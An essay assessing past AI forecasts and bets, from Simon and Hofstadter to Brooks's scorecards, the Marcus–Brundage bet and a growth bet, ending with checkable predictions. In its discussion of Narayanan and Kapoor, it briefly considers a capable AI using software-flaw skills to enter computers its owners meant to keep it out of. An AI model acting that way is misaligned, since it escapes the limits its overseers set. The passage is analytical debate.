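In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 the best machines could diagnose some infections and play good chess. Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of machines that could grease a car and play office politics also failed. Forecasts about driving were too optimistic as well. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla missed both dates.

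Sceptics have made some bad forecasts too. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires, so a better estimate of computer speeds would not have corrected his forecast. Also in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take another ten. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

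Lists of things that AI can't do also go out of date quickly. Gary Marcus showed that language models made mistakes when he asked for a table of every American state. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, GPT-4o left out several states, but o1, another OpenAI model already on sale, listed all fifty. Such lists describe current failures rather than predict future ones, though, and some of Marcus's actual forecasts have been right. He predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and R&D World reports that it met considerable backlash at its launch.

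### How recent experts did

Surveys give a fairer picture than famous quotations, because the researchers record every answer before anyone knows the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the best AI scores on three tests by June 2025. AI experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. None of these is a serious mistake by itself, since things with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. The experts underestimated progress on all three tests, which is more worrying, but scores on such tests tend to rise together, so the three errors amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

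The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has also been too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, new results led the institute to conclude that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

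The panel's forecast about mathematics now looks cautious too. In the institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), published that November, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If $p$ is the chance in each of the fifteen years, and is the same every year, then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15} = 0.6, \qquad p \approx 6\%$$

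The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came a year later. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't discredit the panel. Some optimists erred in the other direction on the same milestone. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades public forecasts, records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

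Forecasts by people who work on AI have both underestimated and overestimated its progress. On 14 January 2026, a METR researcher published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The following month, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), a self-assessment in February 2026 found that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace. At that pace, the scenario's events would take about 50% longer than predicted.

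### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Among sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has the best-documented forecasting record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 1 January 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He had expected companies to deploy a conversational assistant by 2025 that remembered its long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns. ChatGPT avoided repetitive patterns, but in his view no assistant had managed to remember its long-term context. He had also predicted that researchers would agree on the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and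 that it would build on work already published. He was right, though he says he had no idea it would be language models.

In a second update, written in the middle of the year, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, judged seven more predictions early because he thought the outcome was already clear. Three of them concern machines that act in the world, and he had said that none would arrive before 2028:

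- Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027.
- A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. Brooks knows of no robot that does even one of these reliably.
- Robots that carry parcels from a van to inside the front door. He has seen no plausible demonstration, though a nine-year-old could do the job with lighter parcels.

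Brooks's prediction of "no earlier than 2028" comes true if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never, so it can fail only if technology moves faster than he expects. His record is therefore a good test of whether he was too pessimistic but a weaker test of whether he was too optimistic, although he has been frank about that himself.

Brooks also decides whether his own predictions have come true. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their own stops before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks hasn't marked the prediction wrong, because people at Waymo advise the cars remotely and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open. Yet he agreed to count the same service as driverless for his fifty-city prediction. He is applying two standards, though not simply to protect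 himself, since counting Waymo makes the fifty-city prediction easier to refute.

Brooks's next set of predictions runs to 2036, and he expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones for the whole decade. He is a fierce critic of humanoid robots and has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also built and sold humanoids.

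### Which tasks forecasters misjudge

The table brings together nine of these forecasts and marks whether each concerned mental or physical work.

| Forecast | Made in | Kind of work | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any human work by 1985 | 1965 | Both | Too optimistic |
| No chess-only program will beat everyone | 1979 | Mental | Too pessimistic |
| About ten more years until a program wins at Go | 2014 | Mental | Too pessimistic |
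| A Tesla crosses the US by itself by the end of 2017 | 2016 | Physical | Too optimistic |
| Delivery robot shown in a laboratory from about 2025 | 2018 | Physical | Too optimistic |
| No driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | 2018 | Physical | Arguably too pessimistic |
| Assistants with long-term memory in use by 2025 | 2018 | Mental | Too optimistic |
| AI smarter than any single human in 2025 (Musk) | 2024 | Mental | Too optimistic |
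| 60% chance of AI help with a Millennium problem by 2040 | 2025 | Mental | Apparently too pessimistic |

The table isn't enough evidence to conclude that people are too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about thinking machines. Only three of its forecasts are purely physical, and at least two of any three errors must be in the same direction. The errors about mental work go both ways.

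These cases divide better by whether a computer can check the result. Forecasters were too pessimistic about chess, Go and mathematical proof, where it can, and too optimistic about vague or very broad abilities, such as doing any work or being smarter than anyone. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a check of one person's forecasts that August, shows the same split within mental work. Several AI systems had solved every problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but none had met the author's harder target in game design, to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of excellent play.

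This is still a pattern in a handful of cases, which people remember because the forecasts went badly wrong. Collections of forecasts can be just as selective. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found in September that only one of five settled predictions, about an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. But the site deliberately logs the "loudest" predictions, and all five came from people who expected rapid progress. Predictions from the loudest sceptics might have done no better.

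### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024. It is a better test than a quotation because both sides agreed to the terms in advance. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

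At these odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's place would need to be at least 91% sure of winning:

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000 + 2{,}000} \approx 91\%$$

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result of their bet decides only who picks the charity. This makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

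No judge has ruled on any task yet. The last column is an estimate from the evidence available in late 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including the jokes and the characters' motives | No published test under the bet's terms | Unclear |
| Do the same with a new novel | No published test; forecasters in 2025 gave it 99% by 2030 | Probably |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | No published test | Unclear |
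| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No published test of reliability | Unclear |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Success on some very large programs, but not reliably | Partly |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No accepted example | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No accepted example | No |
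| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof, but a mathematician chose the direction | Close |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Claude and Astra have done this with major proofs | Probably |

A later clarification of the proof task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and nobody seems to have published such a trial.

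*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. That may be true of public demonstrations, but the bet's judges are supposed to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost (for example, a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort), even if nobody has tried it because there is no money in it. Several of the entries marked "unclear" could therefore turn out to be successes.

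Brundage could still easily lose. Three of the ten tasks require prize-winning work, and AI must complete at least one of them to reach eight, even if it completes the other seven. If each of those seven has a 90% chance of success by the deadline, each of the three has a 30% chance, and the results are independent, AI has only about a 40% chance of completing at least eight. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the bet depends on its hardest tasks.

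A win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AI is general at mental work, but it would not refute the claim that AI fully matching a human is distant. He and Marcus deliberately left out physical tasks, partly because hardware is unpredictable and partly because Brundage had followed robotics less closely. Marcus's earlier offer to Musk had included a physical task, being a competent cook in "any old random kitchen" (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Supporters raised the pool for that offer to $500,000, but Musk hadn't replied when Marcus and Wadhwa wrote.

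### Large changes without AGI

AI could change a lot soon even if AGI is distant, though people often assume otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects both a distant AGI and substantial change before it. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI comes this century, but in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time.

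Programming has already changed a great deal. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer. Cherny sells a programming tool, and an AI company is not a typical employer. His figure also doesn't measure how much work people still did in choosing and checking what the AI wrote. But even a much lower share would be a large change to a skilled job, whether or not Claude counts as AGI.

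In a smaller example from retail, Observer also reports that about half of the people who use Walmart's app have tried its AI assistant, and that these users place orders 35% larger than others do. A chatbot can therefore reach a huge number of customers without being able to do most human jobs. The larger orders don't prove that the assistant makes people buy more, because someone planning a big shop has more reason to ask for help.

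The blogger Freddie deBoer is closer to the view that little will change. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), he proposed a bet about the next three years and said he would take only present evidence seriously: "Show, don't tell, prove, don't predict." This is a good defence against hype, but it can't show that the next three years will be uneventful, because that is also a prediction.

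Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed argument in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb. Everyone could see that the bomb worked, and it affected the war immediately. They expect AGI to have neither property, for these reasons:

1. A new technology changes the economy only when people adopt it. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise, and lawmakers have to write rules. With electricity and computers this took decades.
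2. Danger depends on power as well as capability. Capability is what a system can do, while power is what people allow it to do, such as spending money or running experiments, and people can limit that.
3. The effects therefore depend on many decisions after the release, so nobody can tell on the day whether a system will transform anything.

They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI has "no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers, or safety".

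The point about adoption is the strongest. When a better model comes out, a hospital can't replace its record system in a week. The point about power is weaker, because capability can sometimes produce power that nobody granted. A system good enough at finding software flaws may be able to get into computers its owners meant to keep it out of. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have strong reasons to supervise their systems and that regulation can add to those reasons. They may be right, but that is a prediction about how companies will behave, and it doesn't follow from the difference between capability and power.

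They also admit that AI systems able to improve themselves repeatedly could break their argument, because progress in AI might then speed up enormously and have sudden effects, even if most of the economy adapted slowly. They want early warning systems for this kind of self-improvement, and add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because AGI and self-improvement could each arrive without the other.

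The opposing view starts from that exception. *AI 2027* describes a cycle in which programs that write code speed up AI research, which produces better models that write better code. A system could drive this cycle without being able to cook, comfort a patient or run a meeting, so automated research could matter before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

How fast the cycle could run depends largely on how much of AI research consists of tasks with results that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, where the work needs few new ideas and the results are easy to verify. It predicts 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. Such a system could make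 a training program run faster, because the speed is easy to measure. Deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of expensive computing is much harder to check. If such decisions cause most of the delay in AI research, the cycle could stay slow even if AI becomes superb at programming.

The two sides can test their disagreement without using the word AGI. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win it. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Moll's side could win even if AI had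 replaced most programmers by then, because large changes to particular jobs needn't produce growth on that scale.

### The forecast as six checkable statements

Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade this prediction. The report did grade its ten predictions from the year before honestly. It counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

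A date alone doesn't fix the problem. A sceptical forum post titled "On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI and AGI will still not be imminent" cites the low scores of leading models on the first two ARC-AGI tests. Astra has since scored 62.7% on the third test, even with the standard harness. The post doesn't say whether such a result should change the forecast.

The forecast that narrow AI will keep outperforming humans while AGI stays undefined and distant is more useful when broken into statements that could prove false. Each statement below follows from part of it.

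| Deadline | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI can do fewer than eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | The judges accept eight or more |
| End of 2028 | The most accurate ten-day global weather forecast comes from a system built for weather | A general-purpose model beats it without using a weather program |
| End of 2028 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no shared definition of AGI with a task list and a pass mark | They publish one |
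| End of 2028 | No AI system beats the median adult on all ten faculties in DeepMind's framework | Independent evaluators report that one does, using unseen questions |
| End of 2029 | No robot can complete 90% of twenty ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes without remote help | An independent trial in at least ten homes shows that one can |
| End of 2029 | Training on sight, touch and movement makes models clearly better at desk work that needs physical judgement, such as checking a building design | A controlled comparison finds little or no benefit |

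The statement about the ten faculties is probably the most likely to prove false, since forecasters have so often underestimated AI's progress on mental tasks with clear scores. If it does, AGI will no longer be distant under definitions that cover only mental work, even if robots still can't do housework in an unfamiliar home. But if no one has compared a leading model with a representative group of adults by the end of 2028, the statement will be untested, and a sceptic shouldn't count it as a success.
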